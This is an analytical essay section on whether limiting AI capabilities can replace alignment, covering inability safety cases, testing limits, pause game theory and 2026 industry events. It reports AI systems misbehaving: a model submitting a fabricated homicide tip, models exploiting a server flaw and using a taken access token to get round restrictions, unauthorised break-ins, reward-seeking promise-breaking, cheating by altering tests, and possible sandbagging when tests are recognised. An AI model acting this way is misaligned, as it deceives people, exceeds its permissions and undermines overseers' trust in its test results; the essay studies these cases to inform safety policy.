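The chance that an AI deliberately causes a catastrophe is the product of two other chances:

P(catastrophe) = P(it tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

Successful alignment lowers the chance that a system will attempt serious harm, and capability limitation lowers the chance that an attempt will succeed. Nobody knows how to measure the first chance for present models, because people can't read a model's goals from its parameters and many different goals are compatible with good behaviour. A supporter of limits can therefore assume that the system will attempt harm, and rely entirely on limiting its ability to succeed. If a system can't plan, persuade people or break into computers at a dangerous level, its attempts will fail whatever its goals are. Alignment offers no such protection if developers misjudge those goals.

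People can also correct a weak system after it does something wrong. *Superintelligence 13* quotes two writers who doubted that controlling an AI would be hard. Brian Clegg thought people could always cut off its electricity, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Kevin Kelly expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked. Both remedies should work on a system too weak to resist them, though they are unreliable against a superintelligence that might resist.

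The first premise still needs a qualification, because even a very simple system can do enormous damage if people connect it to something dangerous. A commenter in the same discussion mentions the doomsday machine in the film *Dr Strangelove*, which can't plan, persuade or hack but automatically destroys the world once triggered. A defender of the argument could add a rule against connecting AI systems to dangerous things, but that would be confinement, and limits on compute or data wouldn't help enforce it.

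### How an inability safety case works

Developers can set out this reasoning formally in an inability safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one whose main claim is that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer breaks this claim down into red lines, which are specific capabilities the system must not have, and gives evidence that the system lacks them. *Safety Cases* (2024) requires the system to be too weak to be dangerous even if someone published it and removed every restriction, so monitoring and filters don't count toward the case.

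For example, a developer might want to show that a model can't break into a bank's network. Under the structure in *Safety Cases*, a team of testers would first list the ways a criminal, or the model itself, might try to break in. They would then design proxy tasks, such as attacking a simulated network, that any system capable of the real attack should also be able to do. Finally, they would train the model on demonstrations by human experts and check that it still failed the proxy tasks.

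The argument also depends on three conditions that are easier to overlook. The extra training has to bring out whatever ability the model has. The model has to stay incapable while in use, even if it learns or people modify it. And the testers have to be roughly as good at finding strategies as the model and its users. If any of these conditions fails, the tests may miss a danger.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) applies the method to systems that might hide their true aims from their developers. A developer can argue either that the system is incapable of such scheming or that its scheming couldn't do serious harm. When the paper appeared, developers mainly argued that their systems couldn't cause a catastrophe because they lacked the necessary capabilities. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* goes further and argues that the company's models were unlikely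 to contribute to a catastrophe through their own actions. The company did not yet depend on this argument, because it had judged Claude Opus 4 below the relevant capability threshold.

An inability case for an ordinary model stops working once models become capable enough. In 2025, three leading companies could no longer rule out that their new models would help someone build a biological weapon. Capability limitation is a way to keep the case valid by deliberately limiting the model's dangerous abilities.

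A deliberate limit can also provide better evidence that a system lacks a dangerous ability. Aircraft engineers work from a detailed specification, so they can analyse many possible failures before the aircraft flies. By contrast, developers discover a language model's abilities only after training it, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains. They therefore depend heavily on tests, which are also central to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an example of how to argue that an AI system lacks dangerous hacking abilities. But a developer who knows that a system was trained on no virology, or that it can produce only protein shapes, has a reason to expect that it lacks certain dangerous abilities even before testing it.

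### Why absence is hard to prove

A failed test shows only that a model didn't do something that time, so tests give a lower bound on its ability. A model that succeeds at some attack once in 1,000 attempts on average would fail 100 tests in a row about 90% of the time, yet an attacker who let it try 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need to see about 3,000 failures in a row. They may manage that for short computer tasks, but hardly for laboratory work or attacks that take days.

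A model's abilities can also grow after testing. Users may give it new tools or train it further, and a model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. A company that builds a product on another company's model may not know when that model changes. To leave a safety margin, developers can test the model with better tools and more training than they expect any user to provide, and release it only if it still falls well short of dangerous capabilities. This is reasonable for a closed model over a limited period. For an open-weight model, nobody can say how large the margin should be, because people may keep improving it for years with methods that don't exist yet.

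A model may also do worse on a test than it could. Its goals then matter again, because a model with the goal of appearing weak could underperform deliberately and make the second factor in the formula look smaller than it is. The main remedy is to train the model further on correct solutions. If it still fails, deliberate underperformance is a less likely explanation, but still possible.

Supporters of limits can reply that a weak enough model couldn't keep up such a pretence. That is surely true of AlphaFold, the protein program, but it is less certain for language models, because even smaller ones can recognise tests. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) places that model in the company's "small, fast model class". Willison (2025) quotes a passage in which Anthropic explains that it chose not to publish the model's full results from one set of misconduct tests because the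 model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. A model would have to recognise a test in order to fail it deliberately, though recognising one doesn't mean it will.

The third premise is therefore most plausible when the system's design or training data give a reason, apart from test results, to expect that it lacks the dangerous capability. The premise is much weaker for a general-purpose model when the only evidence is that the model failed some tests.

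### Many weak systems together

A safety case for one copy of a model doesn't automatically cover many copies working together. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. One copy with one try at each step would complete the attack about once in a million attempts. If ten copies tried each step and needed only one success to move on, they would complete each step 99.9% of the time and the whole attack 98% of the time, using 200 tries in total.

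This calculation assumes that the copies can tell which try worked and that failed tries don't harm the plan. Hackers can often see at once whether a step has worked, but repeated failures might alert the defenders. The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently, but ten copies will do no better than one if they all fail because they lack the same fact.

*Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, an online post about superintelligence, argues that the capability of the individual system matters most. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so a developer who had trained a human-level system could immediately run many copies, which together might be superhuman. The post argues that many copies of a weaker system still couldn't solve problems that require a lot of the best human thinking.

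Many copies of a limited system may do no better than one copy on a problem that depends on one difficult insight. But a large fraud or a long series of break-ins consists mostly of ordinary tasks, which a group of copies can divide up. A claim that a system is unable to do something dangerous should therefore state how many copies it covers, and testers should test groups as well as single copies.

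### Whether a safe system can still be useful

Bostrom doubted that developers could make an AI safe by limiting it and still keep it useful. They would have to prevent it from improving itself enough to escape control. They might also have to restrict its data severely, because a strong AI might infer a great deal from very little information.

If ability were a single quantity, developers would have to find a level high enough for useful work but low enough for safety, and such a level might not exist. Real systems have many abilities at different levels. The organiser of the reading group asked whether this would make it easier or harder to limit an AI by the right amount, and the commenters disagreed.

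One commenter thought it would be easier, because developers could restrict knowledge, speed and memory separately for each skill. This commenter proposed forbidding subjects such as computers, chip design, programming languages and genetics, and admitted that the resulting AI would be of limited use but said it would make an excellent service robot. Another replied that it might be impossible to forbid programming, since understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence.

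The commenter drew a third comparison, with the human brain, to suggest that selective limits would be harder to get right than general ones. A sedative slows the whole brain quite reliably, while a stimulant that speeds everything up can have side effects such as anger or loss of appetite. A stroke may destroy particular abilities, but the commenter cited a patient who still worked out how to dial a telephone within two minutes. A general AI might similarly find another way to do what its developers had tried to prevent.

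The experiments described earlier suggest that whether a limited system is safe without being aligned depends on which ability is limited. The range of limits that would make a system safe but leave it useful looks fairly wide for specialist biology, narrower for hacking and perhaps narrowest for AI research.

Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on what people want from AI. A hospital that wants a program to find tumours in scans gives up little by accepting a narrow system, but a software company that wants an autonomous engineer needs a system with many of the abilities that a strict limit would have to exclude.

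### Whether a safe AI could do the hardest safety research

Many supporters of limits hope that limited AIs will help researchers solve alignment. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues that this can't work for the hardest parts. Aligning a superhuman system would take people a lot of very difficult thinking, and any AI that could do enough of it for them would already be capable enough to be dangerous. Making that AI safe would then be as hard as the original problem.

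One commenter imagined a system that could only prove difficult theorems. It could answer mathematical questions that arise in alignment research, and researchers could break large problems into smaller ones for it. The post's author replied that such a system would help only as much as extra mathematicians would, because it wouldn't understand the purpose of the research. AI models have since solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, so they can clearly prove difficult theorems. Those results don't show whether a narrow system could decide which theorems would make a superintelligence safe.

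Another commenter pointed out that checking work often takes less time than producing it, as in peer review, so people could supervise an AI that did far more research than they could themselves. This is a good answer for proofs, because a computer can check each step, but a weaker one for a plan to align a superintelligence, because people might discover a mistake in a persuasive plan only after relying on it.

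The post offers no direct evidence that every useful contribution requires a dangerous system, and much safety research consists of ordinary experiments. Its claim is more convincing for the few tasks that require a new understanding of the whole problem.

Even if the claim is right, it is a bigger problem for people who want limits to buy time than for those who want limits to replace alignment. Researchers would have to finish alignment research before a temporary limit ended, and limited AIs might help only with the easier parts. Nobody would need an AI to do that research if the limit were permanent.

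### A false tip to the police

The formula at the start of this section covers deliberate attempts to cause a catastrophe. A system can also do harm on a smaller scale without any harmful aim. Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic told the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. The instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The model reached a page about an unsolved murder with a form for tips. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the website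 gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and informed the police in early October, a delay the department called unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

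Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. A limit on dangerous capabilities would not have prevented the incident, because the model only had to read a page, write a few sentences and submit a form, all of which an assistant needs to do to handle paperwork. Its instructions didn't forbid inventing evidence in a murder case, and it failed to recognise that nobody wanted it to. Getting a model to respect such unstated limits is part of alignment.

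Confining the model could have prevented the tip. After the incidents, Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. But people who want an assistant to book appointments can't disconnect it from the internet. They could approve every form themselves, which would take up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

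Haiku 4.5's earlier test results gave little warning. It had a perfect score on Anthropic's test of agentic misalignment, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The test puts models in extreme situations where they might resort to blackmail, and Haiku often recognised these as tests. Refusing to blackmail someone in an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model will treat an ordinary web form.

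The other incidents Anthropic disclosed give some support to capability limits. When Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, couldn't reach a tool it needed on a university's server, it found a flaw in a program there and exploited it to run its own commands. Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", because the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

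Anthropic considers the cases much less severe than four earlier ones, which it describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In the earlier cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

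A weaker model with the same persistence probably wouldn't have got past these restrictions. Limits can therefore reduce the damage a badly behaved system does, even if they don't make bad behaviour less common.

### Whether less training means less misalignment

Some limits might also improve a system's behaviour. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually an automated process, scores the model's outputs. The model may learn to do what the developers intended, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

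The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of artificial documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained the other copy on documents that reversed these preferences. If each copy then did more of what it had been taught the grader wanted than the other copy did, the model was siding with the grader.

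They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a programming task.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
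|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it thought would earn a reward. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the earlier version did, so it was not simply more dishonest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

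The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, at four stages of the training run. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The results changed much less when the documents set those three authorities against one another. This suggests that the training specifically strengthened the grader's influence.

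This result is hopeful for supporters of limits, because if OpenAI had stopped this run early, the model would have been less inclined to put the grader's wishes above its developers'. The comparison is quite well controlled, since all the versions came from the same run and differences in design or pretraining can't explain the change. The researchers also altered the model's beliefs and showed that beliefs about the grader influenced its behaviour. They checked whether later versions had merely absorbed the documents better or had longer to recall them while reasoning, and found that neither explanation was adequate.

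The study covers only one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. During the run, o3 received more training, became more capable and may have learned more about how graders work. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. It also doesn't show what would happen with a smaller model, less pretraining or the safety training that companies normally add. The early version also broke its promise in 24% of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so less training did not make it reliable.

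The kind of training may matter more than the amount. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reward-seeking comes mainly from reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes. They also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on programming exercises by changing the tests. On one choice of programming style, this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points after the extra training, compared with 2 for the original. The extra training had increased reward-seeking without making either model larger.

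If outcome-based reinforcement learning is the main cause of reward-seeking, a cap on total compute would be a poor way to prevent it. Developers could stay under the cap by using less compute for pretraining and more for reinforcement learning, which might make the problem worse. A separate limit on reinforcement learning would address the suspected cause more directly. It might also make safety tests more trustworthy, because a reward-seeking model can do well on an alignment test without being aligned. But reinforcement learning produced much of the recent progress in reasoning and long programming tasks, so developers would have to give up some of the abilities that make these models useful.

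## Whether limits hold when others can build without them

A limit on one developer's systems leaves other developers free to build without it. The argument for replacing alignment with limits therefore requires everyone who could build an unlimited system to keep to the limit for as long as needed. But a developer can gain by breaking a shared limit even if it believes everyone would be safer under one.

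### Two developers and one limit

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep to a limit. The table gives a score for each outcome, and higher is better.

| | B keeps to the limit | B exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | A 2.5, B 2.5 | A 0.6, B 3.2 |
| **A exceeds it** | A 3.2, B 0.6 | A 1.0, B 1.0 |

If B keeps to the limit, A scores 3.2 by exceeding it and 2.5 by keeping to it. If B exceeds the limit, A scores 1.0 by exceeding it too and 0.6 by keeping to it. A therefore does better by exceeding the limit whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5.

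*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), scores the choice two rival countries face between developing advanced AI and holding back. Each country values survival at 1 and control over advanced AI at 4, and they share that control equally unless one pulls ahead. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both hold back, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's score by 0.8, and holding back lowers it by 0.2. If both hold back, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. A country that develops AI alone gets more, 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8, or 3.2.

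Gan chose these values for illustration, and the dilemma depends on them. If control were worth 1 instead of 4, each side would get 0.8 from going ahead alone and 1.15 from shared restraint, so neither would be tempted to go ahead. Developers who fear a catastrophe more, or care less about winning, have less reason to break a limit. But the dilemma could return if even one developer able to build the dangerous system didn't share these priorities.

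### What people give up under a limit

Restraint also gives up whatever good the unlimited systems would have done. In the example above, if holding back meant giving up 1.7 instead of 0.2, each side would get 1.0 from shared restraint, no more than from racing.

How much medicine and science would lose depends on the kind of limit. MIRI's draft treaty would preserve present uses of AI and could permit larger training runs for medicine. Narrow programs such as AlphaFold need little compute. People would mainly lose discoveries that need a general system to plan and interpret research across many fields, but that loss could still be large. If such a system would have produced a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year, a limit that delayed the cure by ten years could lead to up to a million deaths, and a permanent limit might mean that nobody ever found it.

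A limit on AI tools that find software flaws would also leave defenders against cyberattacks worse off if only they obeyed it, because they use these tools to repair programs. Moonshot argues, according to AsiaOne, that open-weight models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. In October 2026 China proposed restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws and banning exports of AI technology that generates malware.

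A limit that applies only to some models can help defenders if they get the stronger models first. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter *Import AI 465* (2026), says the gap of several months between closed and open-weight models gives defenders a short time to prepare before attackers can get today's best hacking abilities without restrictions. A cap on all models would delay the attackers' tools further, but it would also deny defenders that early access.

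### Whether limits only postpone the danger

*Superintelligence 13* warned in 2014 that controls on one AI only buy time, because a less careful developer could overtake it with an unrestricted one. In the discussion, a political scientist complained that the other commenters kept writing about what "we" should do, when politics always includes "them" and even one country has several security agencies that compete and keep secrets from one another.

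Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has made the stronger claim that no system too weak to be dangerous could stop other people from building a dangerous one. In his view, stopping them, for example by disabling the world's AI chips, would take a system with dangerous abilities, and somebody would have to align that system.

This is plausible if an AI has to do the job alone. But governments can inspect data centres and control chip sales without a superintelligence, and a limited AI might help them by searching satellite images or shipping records. Yudkowsky has also come to favour a political solution, and he and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the world needs a strong international agreement against superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers try to set out such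 an agreement in detail.

The researchers proposing the halt want it to buy time for alignment, not replace it. It would last until AI development could proceed safely, which they think could take decades because alignment research is immature and large neural networks are hard to understand. They want governments to start soon, before AI chips spread more widely and AI systems speed up AI research. To get other countries to join the agreement, members could offer them access to permitted AI, or use economic sanctions and visa bans.

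A temporary limit is also much easier to maintain than a permanent one. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone evades the limit and builds a dangerous system, the total chance is about 10% over five years and about 64% over fifty. Researchers who need only five years to solve alignment could reasonably accept a 10% risk. Someone who never intends to solve it would have to keep the yearly chance close to zero indefinitely.

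Delay is worth little if nobody uses the time. Researchers could study alignment, governments could set up inspection agencies, and companies could fix vulnerable software. Some of this work requires strong models, either to study or to use as tools, so a very strict limit may slow it down.

### How safety research can make a pause worthwhile

Gan's paper tries to work out what a pause would achieve and how long countries would keep to it. The model has three components:

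- **Compute** is the stock of chips, data centres and electricity. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, even during a pause.
- **Capability** runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Without a pause, the leading country takes 18 months to get from 0 to 1.
- **Safety knowledge** comes from safety research and makes every later system less dangerous. A year of research at the normal rate reduces the danger at each level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been.

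The formula for the danger at any moment is:

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here λ is the risk of catastrophe per unit of time, h is the danger of having a system of the current capability, k is the danger of training a stronger one, "speed" is how fast capability is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. During a pause the speed is zero, so the danger from training disappears. The danger from the current system remains but shrinks as S grows.

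The second country starts six months behind. At first, 81% of its progress comes from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. It has less to learn as it gets closer, so if the leader stopped, the second country would need 12 months to catch up.

In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 27% if both pause for a year and continue safety research, and to 2.3% if they pause for three years. These figures assume that the first country to reach a capability of 1 ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. The benefit of a pause depends heavily on this assumption. Without it, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year pause is 79% rather than 7%.

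When one country acts alone, the results are mixed. If only the leader pauses for a year, the chance of catastrophe falls to 29%, almost as low as when both pause. But a rule that slows the leader whenever the monthly risk gets too high raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%. The rule slows the leader most when the leader's systems are already very capable, which gives the racing rival time to catch up and create the same danger.

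The starting risk comes from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and Gan assumed many of the other inputs. The percentages are useful for comparing policies within the model but are weak evidence of the real chance of disaster.

### Why growing chip stocks make cheating easier

Each country in an agreed pause scores 2.5 if it keeps to the agreement, but it could secretly resume development. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country resumes too and both score 1.0, the same as in a race. If they don't, the cheating country scores 3.2. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of detection reaches about 32%, because its expected score is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

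The required 32% chance of detection is surprisingly low, but inspectors have to find the secret programme before it catches up with the other country. Chip stocks keep growing during the pause, so a programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner, even though neither country's AI has visibly improved. Inspectors then need more frequent or more thorough checks to have the same chance of finding it in less time. Gan assumes that both countries pay for the monitoring and that its cost rises in proportion to its intensity.

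| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | Score for cooperating after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the countries will pay for monitoring only while cooperation leaves them with at least that much. In this example the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, a period Gan calls the agreement's clock. For comparison, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040.

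Other assumptions change the date considerably. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would remain worthwhile for 31.8 months, after which a secret programme would not have time to catch up before the scheduled end of the three-year pause. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would remain worthwhile for only 10.9 months. If the two countries also committed to equal safety research and let inspectors check it, cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more, and the agreement could last 25.5 months.

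More evenly matched rivals have less time. If the second country had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement would then be impossible at the original monitoring cost, but one could begin at half that cost. This matters because a country's compute can grow faster than outsiders realise, for example through smuggling.

The model has two weaknesses that affect its main conclusion. It treats catching up with the paused leader as a decisive victory, but in Gan's simulation the leader still reaches the top level first if it restarts on schedule. A secret programme would then be worth the risk only if a temporary lead were useful in itself, for example militarily. The model's penalty for cheating, a threat to restart, is also hard to believe when the risk is high. A country that discovered cheating might prefer to keep waiting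 if a race would very probably end in catastrophe. When Gan uses the high risk from the simulation, the threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement is then worthwhile only until month 10.4.

The dates therefore shouldn't guide a real treaty. The argument for the clock is more convincing, because it assumes only that more chips let a secret programme go faster. Negotiators who compared only the two countries' best models would miss the change. They could slow the clock by limiting chip production as well as training, or by investing early in cheaper inspection. Better algorithms would presumably speed up the clock as more chips do, which supports MIRI's case for restricting research too.

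If chip stocks keep growing and monitoring never gets cheaper, a permanent limit becomes harder to enforce, because the time available to catch a secret programme shrinks towards zero. A 32% chance of detection is also only enough to deter a country that calculates as the model assumes. A country that cheated anyway would succeed about two-thirds of the time.

### What happens when a limit ends

If the stock of chips grows during a pause, developers can advance much faster when it ends. At Gan's growth rate, compute increases 64-fold in three years. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so research would run eight times as fast. Progress that would have taken 18 months before the pause would take about three and a half months afterwards.

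Such a jump would leave people less time to notice and correct problems at each level of capability. They might still be testing one system when developers finish the next. More efficient methods developed under a cap could make the jump larger.

Gan's estimate of a 2.3% risk after a three-year pause leaves out the possibility that haste itself causes mistakes. In the formula, doubling the speed of progress doubles the danger of training at each moment but halves the time it lasts, so the total danger from training is unchanged. Overall danger falls slightly, because the world spends less time at each level. If haste does cause mistakes, the estimate understates the risk of a sudden restart.

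Governments could reduce the jump by raising the cap in steps and testing the systems at each step before allowing the next. They could also restrict chip production so that fewer unused chips were available when the cap ended. But developers would have more incentive to break the agreement as idle chips accumulated, and it could collapse before the steps were complete. A limit that might end suddenly could therefore make the later danger worse, unless safety research had advanced enough to compensate.

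### Whether scarcity would favour designs based on theory

Limits might also change which kind of advanced AI researchers build first. Even if today's methods lack some principles of general intelligence, they may still produce it with enough compute and data. Evolution isn't intelligent, but it produced intelligent people through an enormous amount of trial and error. It selected for reproduction, yet people pursue many other things. An AI produced by a similar search might also have goals its developers never intended.

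If compute and data were scarce, that search might be impossible. Researchers would have more reason to look for an efficient design based on a theory of learning and reasoning, and a design they understood might be easier to align. This resembles the earlier argument that size limits encourage better abstractions, except that here the result would be a benefit.

Whether a compute cap works depends on three amounts of compute. To use invented numbers, suppose dangerous AI would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. With the right theory, it would take 10^24 FLOP if researchers ignored alignment and 10^25 if they aligned it, because safeguards take extra compute. A cap of 10^26 would then be ideal, since it would rule out today's brute-force methods but leave enough compute for an aligned system.

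A stricter cap could be worse. Under a cap of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, someone with the right theory could build a dangerous system but not an aligned one. A cap below 10^24 would prevent both, but if governments later raised it gradually, it would pass through the range where only the unaligned system could be built. Gradual increases help to avoid a sudden jump, but in this case they would be riskier than raising the cap all at once.

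Nobody knows the three amounts. Alignment could require little compute, since good theory might improve a system's abilities and its alignment together, and an AI clever enough to transform the world should be able to work out what people value if it is motivated to do so. Or alignment could require more compute than the brute-force search, in which case no cap could block the search and still allow alignment. Scarce compute could also lead researchers to an efficient design before anyone knew how to align it. In a bad case, which Byrnes fears, that design would be powerful and run on one gaming chip. The argument is a reason to avoid the strictest possible cap, but regulators can't yet use it to decide where to set one.

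### What developers and governments did in 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its original safety policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

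The policy calls this a collective action problem because, if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

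In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so its test results were weak grounds for asking others to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And some safeguards, such as protecting a model against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company alone.

Anthropic reasons as developer A does in the table, and if every developer does the same, nobody pauses. However, the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Conditional commitments like these could bring both developers to the better outcome, but only if each can check what the other is doing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's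 October filing for a stock-market listing that Anthropic still would not slow down alone.

In July an AI system broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to raise its score on a hacking test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to strengthen its defences. The pause suggests a company will hold back after a shock even without an agreement, but it was a response to one incident and didn't bind any competitor.

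In the same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In September Pachocki went further. He wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

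These statements show that many people inside the companies want a shared limit. They are much weaker evidence that the companies would keep to it, since most of the signatories' employers were still racing when they signed. A company also gives up much less by asking for tools to slow down later than by slowing down now.

Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability unilaterally, and the limit did not restrain competitors such as DeepSeek. The limit loosens as other companies' models improve, which fits Moonshot's view, reported by Maier, that hacking ability should spread gradually.

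MIRI's draft treaty requires the cooperation of the United States and China. By the end of 2026, both had spoken of guardrails for AI, but neither had published any limits on training or capability, so they had no shared limit to follow or break. China's proposed export controls would restrict which hacking tools can leave the country, but not which ones its companies may build.
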